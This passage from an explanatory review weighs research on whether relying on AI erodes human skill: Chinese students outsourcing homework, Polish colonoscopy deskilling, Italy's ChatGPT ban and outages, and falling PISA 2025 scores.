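| Time per assignment | down from 64 to 45 minutes | 6–10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | two years or more |
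| College entrance exam | −18% | two years or more |

Monthly exam marks hardly changed in the first month, fell for about six months, then levelled off. Entrance exam results took about two years to fall as far. The slower fall is plausible because a monthly exam tests recent learning, while an entrance exam covers several years of work. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material without it.

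The entrance exam losses in the table apply only to the earliest users. The average loss among all users who sat an entrance exam in June 2025, many of whom had started recently, was about 7%. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) applies the 24% and 18% losses to students overall, which makes the average loss look about three times as large as it was.

Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% in the monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. The third of students with the best marks beforehand lost 24%, compared with 16% for the weakest third. Losses averaged 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Most experiments on AI and learning have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they would not have covered the social sciences, where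 losses were largest here.

Few people were well placed to notice the decline. A teacher typically saw each student in one subject, where falls of this size are fairly common even without AI, appearing in about 4% of monthly records. Administrators could see the county average, but Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered it by only 3.4% by June 2024, because few students had started using it. Students and parents saw all the marks, but the marks fell gradually, and students often mistake the effort of working something out for a sign that they are learning badly.

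### Homework as a measure of skill

Students without AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, and those who spent longer did better in both homework and exams. More than half of AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. These students scored about as well on homework as a chatbot would on similar questions, but their exam marks were very low. Strömberg and colleagues infer that they were outsourcing their homework, meaning they handed in work AI had done. The researchers count students as outsourcing if they averaged under 50 minutes, which was true of 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months. Half of these longer-term users averaged under 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing.

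Nobody watched the students work, so outsourcing is a reasonable inference rather than an observation. The gap between the groups is also surprisingly clear-cut, given that students could copy from one another long before chatbots. Some of that copying may not show up in the monthly averages.

AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, and they got higher homework scores. These users' exam marks before they used AI had been about average, so they weren't simply better students. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that AI is therefore not the real problem, because users do as well as non-users who study for the same time. An earlier version of Riley's essay, *the 50 percent problem*, replies that controlling for study time erases the study's main finding. The reply is right about the total harm, since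 AI allowed students to study less. Richards's comparison tests only whether an hour of homework teaches less when a student has AI, and the answer seems to be no.

Spending less time on homework doesn't fully explain the drop in marks. Students saved about two and a half hours a week, or 5–6% of their total study time, but lost 20% of their marks. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practising from memory teaches more than other kinds of study, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other schoolwork too. Students who rarely have to struggle may also lose stamina, which other researchers measure by how soon people give up.

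Whatever the mechanism, homework stopped being a reliable sign of learning. Better homework went with better exam marks among non-users, but with worse marks among AI users whose homework scores were above average. A parent who looked only at homework could have thought a child in serious trouble was doing very well.

Adults' work can mislead in the same way. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without AI. More educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.14 with it. A gap remained in a follow-up exercise that everyone did without AI, so the assisted scores had hidden a difference in skill.

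The evidence from university grades is mixed. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes an analysis of more than 500,000 grades at the University of California, Berkeley. In courses heavy on writing or programming, the share of top grades had risen by 13 percentage points since ChatGPT came out, with the rise concentrated in unsupervised homework. But Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found only small effects at the University of Michigan, and these depended on how they accounted for the pandemic. They also found that, since before ChatGPT came out, instructors had been moving away from the kinds of assessment AI can do, which may have limited grade inflation.

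### Whether AI caused the fall

The argument that AI caused the losses depends mainly on how similar the students were beforehand. In September 2022, future AI users averaged 99.3 in their exams and students who never took up AI averaged 98.5. The two groups' marks then moved almost in parallel until the users started. The groups also had similar proportions of boys, rural families and students in each grade.

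They also looked similar in family income, but the income records are hard to believe. The records show about half of all families earning less than 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month, in a county where GDP per person is close to $500 a month. This makes the similarity in income less reassuring, though the error need not affect the exam marks, which came from a separate system.

Teachers wrote the monthly exams and might have made them easier as more of their students struggled. Strömberg and colleagues therefore looked at county-wide exams, in which students at different schools answered the same questions, and found a similar loss of about 23%. Teachers also had no influence over the entrance exams. The experts who write them live in a closed facility until the exams are over, and two examiners mark each written answer without knowing whose it is.

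Only five non-users in the whole sample lost 20% or more over six months, which is good evidence against most rival explanations. For example, a student who falls ill or loses interest in school might start using AI and stop working at about the same time, making AI look responsible for a decline that was coming anyway. But such declines should also have appeared among students without AI, who were the large majority in 2022 and 2023. The evidence is weaker against explanations based on events that came along with AI, such as getting a first smartphone. A new phone gave students games and videos in 2022, and by 2025 it also gave them a chatbot. The study did not record who had a phone.

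### Remembered start dates

Henkel (2026), a discussion titled *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, describes three weaknesses. Students reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams.

Self-reported start dates matter most, because the whole comparison depends on them. Teachers asked students to look up when they had registered with each AI tool, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues consider two kinds of error. If students had named a month too late, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported start, and they did not. If students had named a month too early, the fall would have seemed to begin slowly but would eventually have reached the same size. Students may also have fitted the date to their marks. A student whose marks collapsed in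 spring 2024 might assume that they had started using AI at about that time, which would make the break look cleaner than it was.

Some of the earliest start dates are hard to accept. The paper reports how far marks had fallen five months after first use, beginning with February 2023, so the first students in this series must have started in September 2022. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, in August 2023. Older text generators existed, and some Chinese students used location-masking software to reach OpenAI's models, but few teenagers in this county are likely to have used either for homework in autumn 2022. Yet the estimated loss for the earliest starters was about 25%, larger than for those who started later. Either many of them misremembered when they started, or something other than AI lowered their marks.

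This problem also affects the entrance exam results. Anyone with at least two years of use by June 2025 had started by June 2023, so the figures of 24% and 18% come from the students whose start dates are least believable. The researchers also could not check for parallel trends beforehand, because students sit each entrance exam only once. Instead, they used each student's last monthly exam before the student started using AI.

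Among students who sat the entrance exam in June 2025, those who started using AI earlier had also used it for longer. They may have lost more because of that longer use, or because they differed from later users. Their monthly exams help a little to separate these explanations. Losses on those exams reached their full size after about six months and then stopped growing, so early users don't seem to have been much more vulnerable in general. The slow build-up of losses in the entrance exams is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

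The homework results have better support from other research. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics learning platform, rather than anyone's memory. They compared word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with problems that students solve on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT came out, college students' time on word problems fell by about 2.8% a quarter, or 27% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. The high school figure is close to the 30% drop in homework time in China.

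This method compares kinds of problem rather than kinds of student, so it can still work when every student uses AI. It will stop working once students can give AI the graph problems as easily as the others.

### How large is 1.4 standard deviations?

The loss in monthly exams was 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for an education study. If marks follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. *the 50 percent problem* puts American students' loss in mathematics after the pandemic at about 0.25 standard deviations.

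The loss is so large in standard deviations partly because the exam score is an average of seven to nine subjects. A student who does badly in one subject often does better in another, so averages vary less than marks in a single subject, and dividing the loss by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger number. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, which is enough to move an average student to about the 20th percentile and is still more than three times the pandemic figure.

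Strömberg and colleagues think a loss this large is plausible because AI changes so much about how students work. Their best support is an experiment, discussed below, in which unrestricted AI lowered mathematics marks by 17%. A large effect is also harder to attribute to a hidden difference between the groups, since that difference would have to be large too. But the data cover only one county, one education bureau supplied nearly all the records, and some dates and incomes are doubtful, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure until someone finds a similar one elsewhere.

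### What the remaining fifth could not show

By June 2025, only about 5,000 students said they had never used AI. Only their marks could show how the others would have done without it, but these students were unusual, at least in that four in five of their classmates had used AI.

Non-users may also have been affected by AI. To check for this spillover, Strömberg and colleagues tested whether non-users did worse in classes with more users. They estimated that going from a class with no users to one full of them lowered a non-user's score by 1.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a loss of about 3.3 points to a gain of 1.1, so the test rules out a large effect within classes but not a modest one. For the share of users in a whole year group at a school, the range runs from a loss of about 5.6 points to a gain of 3.8, which easily includes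 the hypothetical spillover of 4 points.

The test also adjusts for each month, which removes anything that affected all the county's classes at once. None of the exams has a fixed scale either, because teachers write new monthly papers and the province writes new entrance papers every year. If every student in the county had become slightly worse at writing an argument, examiners might have set slightly easier questions, and the non-users' average would have stayed near 100.

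The county estimate also leaves out any shared loss. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that AI had lowered the average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025, a loss that should be large enough to show up in national averages if it were typical. They got this figure by multiplying the average loss among users by the share of students who used AI, as the researcher in the invented example did, rather than by observing the fall directly.

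One of the study's more hopeful results is therefore difficult to interpret. The loss five months after first use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they followed only the students who said they had started in October 2022, and suggest that students or teachers were adapting. That is reasonable, but the gap between users and non-users would also shrink if non-users were losing ground. For example, if users lose 20 points and non-users lose 4, the measured loss is 16. The high early figure also comes from the students with the doubtful start dates, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

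The total loss could still be growing even though the penalty per student has eased, because the share of students using AI rose much faster than the penalty fell. *the 50 percent problem* also points out that companies now market AI agents that can complete students' work for them, so the loss per student may not keep falling.

### Experiments that disagree

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, because chance decides who gets AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one in 2025 with about 1,000 Turkish high school students. Some practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor that would give them the answers. The tutor improved their practice work but lowered their scores by 17% on a closed-book test in the same 90-minute session. Other students had a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. According to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework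 for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, that version largely avoided the harm. Barshay, a journalist who covered the experiment, reports that Bastani's team compared the AI to autopilot, which US regulators had advised pilots to use less so that they could still fly without it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without AI.

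The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test and 3.9 points higher a week later. Their unaided essays were better by 0.24 standard deviations. The immediate test had only five questions, so the gain on it was about a third of a question per student. An earlier version of the paper found that students who had been allowed to use AI broke the rules more often on the immediate test, although Contractor and Reyes thought this explained at most a modest part of the gain.

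| Study | Students | Tool | Study time with AI | Unaided scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high school | Tutor that gives answers | One session | −17% |
| Contractor and Reyes | US undergraduates | Ordinary ChatGPT | Same as without AI | +13%, then +8% after a week |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese secondary | Whatever they chose | Homework time down 30% | −20% after six months |

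Length alone can't explain the disagreement, because Bastani's team found a loss within 90 minutes. The kind of work probably matters more. Students learn mathematics by solving problems, so a tutor that supplies the answer removes the practice. Bastani's tutor was especially easy to get answers from because it already had the homework questions loaded. A student trying to understand gene editing can learn a lot from a clear explanation, and 56% of the students with access to AI asked ChatGPT to explain concepts.

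The instructions differed too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, that a test would follow, and that their payment depended on how well they did. The students worked under supervision and spent as long learning as those without AI. The Chinese students worked at home, could finish as quickly as they liked, and got higher homework marks for handing in a chatbot's answers. These differences fit the Chinese finding that users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. They also fit an experiment at Harvard, in which physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed tutor than in class.

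How the students used ChatGPT seems to matter as well. Contractor and Reyes classed 9% of their AI users as mainly having it write for them, and when these students wrote unaided a week later, their essays were no longer better. But students chose how to use it, so the ones who delegated may have been less interested from the start. The classification is also unsettled, as Contractor and Reyes had put 32% of users in this group in the July version of the paper.

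An experiment's length may also matter because the loss in China took about six months to build up, as students learned to get AI to do more of their work and fell behind on material that later lessons relied on. A one-week experiment would miss this even if its participants were Chinese teenagers. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, an official asks whether people who carefully design and test AI tools for schools are missing the bigger story. The Chinese results suggest they may be, since most students chose general chatbots even though tutoring tools that withhold answers were often cheap or free.

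A longer experiment could settle much of the disagreement, but few teenagers would agree to give up AI for two years. Schools could instead choose classes at random to do their homework in supervised sessions without AI, and leave students free to use it at home for anything else. If those classes did better in exams than the others, it would show that outsourcing homework to AI was part of the cause. This comparison doesn't need students who have never used AI.

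## Losing access to AI: Polish endoscopists and Italy's ChatGPT ban

Even when everyone uses AI, researchers can measure how people manage without it when they temporarily lose access. The Chinese students had to work without it every month in closed-book exams. Workers lose access when a government blocks a chatbot, a server fails or a clinic switches its software off on some days.

When people lose access to AI, we can compare how well they work with it and without it. The gap measures their dependence on AI, but it can't show whether they have lost any skill, because someone who always needed help would have the same gap. Measuring lost skill also requires knowing how well they worked before they had AI. Suppose a translator managed 10 pages a day before AI, manages 16 with it, and manages 8 when it fails. The translator depends on AI for 8 pages a day but has lost only 2 pages' worth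 of skill.

### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancer and adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the software on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before AI arrived, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre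 after its arrival. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers.

| Procedures | Patients | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The growths they missed were probably small, because the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 procedures.

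### Other explanations for the fall

The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age, sex and whether patients had alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group. But the centres had not recorded a reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

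The doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Doctors may have rushed or grown tired, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent on each inspection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

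Chance may have exaggerated the fall too. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as would happen if some of their earlier success had been luck. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The five female doctors therefore account for about two-thirds of the 39 missing patients.

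Budzyń and colleagues reply that such experienced doctors, who had qualified nearly 28 years earlier on average, were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. But the doctors' experience also makes it harder to believe that AI eroded their skill in that time. A lapse in attention is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A habit of searching less thoroughly could form within weeks.

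The results with the software on are a further reason for doubt. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points on average. In Poland, the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than it had been before anyone used AI, though this difference could be chance. Busier clinics or different patients would have lowered the rate with or without AI, and less attentive doctors might have too. The study can't separate these causes. The unassisted rate would be the same if the clinics' circumstances took away 4 points and lost skill took away 2, or the reverse.

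Nearby clinics without AI would have been a useful comparison, because they went through the same winter and the same suspension of screening. But the four centres all introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so none could serve as a control for the others.

If the fall in skill is real, it also casts doubt on the trials that found a benefit. Doctors in those trials usually worked with AI on some patients and without it on others. If using AI made them worse at working without it, the trials compared AI with a weakened version of ordinary care. In Poland, AI seems to add 2.9 points compared with unassisted procedures in the same months, but nothing compared with the period before AI was introduced. Kehoe made a similar mistake when he compared lead workers with colleagues at the same contaminated plant.

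### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They recorded the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory to identify the polyp.

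| Period | Six experienced doctors | Seven less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After removal | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI was removed differed significantly from its results before AI. The trial is large, but it doesn't rule out some loss, since the plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after the removal.

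Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once people stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors' last period lasted months, so averaging could have hidden an early dip. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, is closer to the Polish one because AI remained in use in half of the examination rooms. Detection rates without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss. Together, the later studies make a large, lasting loss less likely, but they don't show whether doctors pay less attention while they are using AI regularly.

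### Reserve skill

A lower unassisted detection rate doesn't necessarily mean worse care while AI is available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities, 42 of which had received AI devices. Detection rose with AI among doctors at every skill level.

The Polish doctors, if they did lose something, lost reserve skill, meaning the unassisted ability that people rarely need while AI works well but do need when it is missing or wrong. With invented numbers, suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, find them in 36% with it, and find them in only 22% without it once they are used to it. If the software runs for a share *s* of procedures, then

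detection rate = 36*s* + 22(1 − *s*)

This is higher than the old 28% whenever *s* is above about 43%. If the software runs 98% of the time, the rate is 35.7%, so patients as a group are much better off. The 2% examined without it are worse off than they would have been before AI, and if the software failed everywhere on the same day, all of that day's patients would be worse off too.

Doctors may need their own detection skills even when the software is running, because it can miss polyps. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, wrote in response to the Polish study that AI does little to help doctors find serrated polyps, a type that can also become cancer. A doctor who waits for the software to mark a polyp could overlook these.

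van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may practise one part of a task less and put the effort into other parts, such as examining more of the bowel wall. They do not think this is harmful in itself. In their view it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need if AI is "absent, degraded, or misleading". This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants to abandon the software, but nobody has shown that the Polish doctors put the attention they saved to good use.

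The American veterans' facilities could provide a better test. If the 42 equipped facilities turned the software off on a few randomly chosen days, researchers could compare their doctors' unassisted rates with those at facilities that never received it. Both groups would go through the same seasons and changes in national policy.

### A minimum that rises with AI

Doctors also have a minimum detection rate to meet, and it has gone up. In 2006, the American College of Gastroenterology and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended that doctors find adenomas in at least 25% of men and 15% of women in screening colonoscopies. They raised these minimums to 30% and 20% in 2015, then to 40% and 30% in 2024, or 35% overall. The main reasons were better equipment and evidence that patients of doctors with higher detection rates get fewer cancers later, rather than AI.

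AI could still make the minimum useless as a check on how well doctors perform without it. In the invented example, a clinic that uses AI for nearly every patient reports about 36% and passes the 2024 minimum, which it would have failed at its old rate of 28%. If the societies then based a new minimum on current practice, most of their data would come from AI-assisted procedures. The new minimum would be higher, doctors would meet it with AI, and the fall in their unassisted rate from 28% to 22% would not appear anywhere.

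A separate minimum for unassisted work would solve the problem only if the societies didn't base it on how unassisted doctors perform now. Otherwise the minimum would drop along with their skill, much as the average IQ stayed at 100 while test performance changed. Van de Sande's team recommends that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of practice with the software off. Hospitals can then compare the results with their records from before AI.

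### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. The block affected the whole country at once, with little warning, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept their access.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the block's effect on programmers' output using data from more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released within three weeks of the block, reported that output halved in the first two working days and then recovered. The fall appeared only in releases of finished software, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. These users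 normally released something on only about 2.4% of days.

A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It compared the output of more than 36,000 users in the four working days before the block and the four after it, and found no significant overall effect. Italian users did become less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and requests for changes. Users with newer accounts became slightly more active, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that mistakes in ChatGPT's code had been slowing down less experienced programmers, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They also say that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. A block on today's far better models would probably have a different effect.

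Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole block and the four weeks after it. They found that coding output fell by 6.4% during the block and that knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6% once access returned.

The longer period makes this the better test of a sustained effect, but 6.4% is an average over all programmers, including those who didn't use ChatGPT, which was then four months old. If a quarter of the programmers relied on it, their output would have had to fall by about a quarter to produce that average. That would be a large drop, given that other AI coding tools were still available.

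Bonabi and colleagues also report that programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, which they interpret as slower skill acquisition. They counted a language as new if the programmer hadn't used it in a project before. But a programmer can publish a project in an unfamiliar language if ChatGPT writes most of it, so the drop may show only that people stopped attempting what they couldn't do alone. Measuring skill would have required testing what programmers could write in the language without help.

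Many Italians bypassed the ban. Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymous network Tor both jumped after it began. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working. These studies therefore measured how programmers coped with losing one product, including the time they spent getting around the ban, rather than how well they could program without AI.

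All three comparisons also begin in early 2023, when many programmers were already using ChatGPT, so they can estimate dependence but not lost skill. GitHub has records from before ChatGPT existed, but programmers would not have lost much skill in the four months between ChatGPT's release and the ban.

*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes another study, which used changes in Italian firms' share prices during the block to estimate the value of generative AI to business. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, which may have little to do with what employees can do without AI.

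### Outages

Governments rarely block chatbots, but chatbots often break down. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 such breakdowns from 2025 and 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people run automated trading programs. The blockchain records the release of each new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could examine building programs separately from running them.

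On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to about two-thirds of normal. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in operation traded as usual. This suggests that developers used AI to write and test code, and that the interruption delayed their work for a few days. The rebound also shows why output during an outage can be a misleading measure of skill. People who expect AI back the next day may put off a task, so output would fall sharply whether or not they could have done the work alone.

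The same method has shown that investors rely on AI. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a study in which stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially in shares of companies with fresh news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses unexpected outages to test whether AI leads small investors to trade alike, and concludes that AI turns errors that would have cancelled out into errors many investors share. Outages suit this question well because they remove the shared influence from everyone at once.

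Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept the speed they had gained, probably because they had learned from its suggestions. An outage can therefore reveal learning as well as dependence.

### Putting the work off

Studies of output can't show why it falls. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, were asked to go without language models for four working days. Ten people completed the study. Some postponed tasks until it ended or gave them up, and others accepted lower standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct emails to a professor decided that the English didn't have to be perfect.

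Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps should not count as lost skill, because people had arranged their work around instant help. This is a fair reading of the delays and rough emails, and participants also said they understood their work better when they did it themselves. But all ten said that using AI had held back their skills, and a junior developer admitted being unable to catch a bug. A study of a few volunteers can't show how far that is true. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing people again after several weeks without AI. Someone who has only lost a routine should improve quickly, while someone who has lost a skill may need much longer. The researchers would also need to check how soon each person gave up, since a lack of persistence can look like a lack of ability.

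One undergraduate in the diary study had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, and would have refused to take part if one had been due that week. Taking AI away from this student would show that they can't program alone, but not what they might have learned without it. People who never used AI lose nothing when it is removed, so comparing their work before and after can't reveal any harm that other people's use has done to them.

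The Norwegian trial could compare its less experienced doctors with their own earlier work because each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. Trainees may soon use AI from their first colonoscopy, which would leave no earlier work without AI to compare. Their hospitals could turn AI off for, say, every tenth procedure and compare the results with those of earlier trainees at the same stage, whose detection rates are in Norway's national colonoscopy registry. The comparison would have to allow for differences in patients and equipment, but it would include doctors who had never learned to work without AI.

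## PISA 2025: falling reading scores and AI use among 15-year-olds

A hospital trial or an outage shows how some people manage without AI. To find out whether a whole generation has changed, researchers have to test successive generations on the same scale, as the Norwegian army did. The largest test of this kind is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. The OECD published the results in September 2026, the first since chatbots became common in schools.

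### How PISA measures a whole population

PISA always tests 15-year-olds, so differences in age can't explain a change between rounds. The OECD tests only a sample of students in each country, which its *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) compares to an opinion poll. The 760,000 students tested in 2025 represent about 33 million. Each round tests a new sample, so researchers can compare the 15-year-olds of 2025 with those of 2015 even if every student now uses AI.

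Every round includes new questions, so the OECD needs a way to tell a weaker group of students from a harder test. It reuses some questions from earlier rounds and keeps them secret. Suppose 60% of students solved an old question in 2022 and 55% solve it in 2025. If 55% of the 2025 students also solve a new question, the two are about equally hard, so about 60% of the 2022 students would probably have solved the new one. By doing this with many questions, the OECD can put both rounds on one scale. It originally set the scale so that students in OECD countries averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100. It does not reset the average each round, so the average can fall.

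The link between rounds is never exact, because it relies on a small selection of carried-over questions, and another selection would have given a slightly different result. Some of these questions may also have become harder for reasons unrelated to skill, as some of the Norwegian army's vocabulary questions probably did. The OECD estimates this uncertainty, which it calls the link error, and allows for it when deciding whether a change is statistically significant. Testing more students would not reduce it. The error shifts every country's score in the same direction, so it matters most when researchers ask whether all countries have declined together, and it largely cancels out when they compare one country's change with another's.

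Some subjects also have a firmer link than others. According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, each round tests one main subject in detail. That was science in 2025, mathematics in 2022 and reading in 2018, so the latest reading scores rest on fewer questions than the science scores. The OECD checked whether the fall in reading could be a measurement artefact and concluded that this was unlikely.

### What fell, and when

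In 2025 the OECD averages in reading and mathematics were the lowest since PISA began. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives the changes since 2022. Subtracting these from the changes over the whole decade shows how much scores had changed by the 2022 test, which students took before ChatGPT was released.

| Change in OECD average (points) | 2015–2022 | 2022–2025 | 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
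| Reading | −14 | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | −13 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | −4 | −3 | −7 |

The OECD estimates that 15-year-olds typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, although the gain ranges from about 10 in Serbia to about 25 in the United Kingdom. The fall in reading therefore amounts to well over a year of learning. The 3-point change in science since 2022 is not statistically significant.

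Half of the fall in reading and more than half of the fall in mathematics came before chatbots. Reading scores peaked in about 2012, and mathematics scores held steady until 2018. *How did student performance in mathematics, reading and science change*, an OECD summary reposted by Careers News, reports that reading fell by 10 points and mathematics by almost 15 between 2018 and 2022. From 2022 to 2025, the decline in reading sped up from about 2.5 points a year to almost 5, while the decline in mathematics slowed from almost 4 points a year to 3. If AI caused a new decline after 2022, it is visible only in reading. At the earlier pace, reading would have lost 7 or 8 points by 2025 anyway, so about 6 points of the fall could be due to something new. This estimate is fragile because the earlier pace includes the pandemic and might not have continued.

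Part of the decline also starts long before students are 15. In *Insights and Interpretations*, Schleicher (2026), who directs the OECD's work on education, compares PISA with PIRLS, a reading test taken mainly by 9- and 10-year-olds. He finds that falls in PIRLS scores between 2016 and 2021 foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA reading. Chatbots can't have caused a weakness that was already present in primary school in 2021.

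Chatbots also did not start the decline in the skills that many people expect them to weaken. Between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates fell especially on reading tasks that required them to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information, and least on tasks that required finding a single fact.

The OECD found no simple relationship between the length of pandemic school closures and later reading scores. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading score fell about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and had no significant change. The OECD's other possible explanations include less reading for pleasure, more time on social media and more absence from school. It also reports that students put less effort into the test than in earlier rounds, and that more of them gave fast, wrong answers.

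### What students reported about AI

The 2025 questionnaire asked students how often they used AI chatbots for four purposes in their schoolwork: summarising a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, drafting texts for writing assignments, and "to help me learn". The OECD reports that 46% of students across OECD countries used a chatbot at least once a week to help them learn. Only 14% never or almost never used one for any of the four purposes. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that this share was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam.

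After accounting for family background, students who never or almost never used AI to draft texts averaged 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day. Students who did not use AI for summarising or research also scored higher than those who did. But students who used AI once or twice a week to help them learn scored about as well as non-users, while those who did so daily scored lower.

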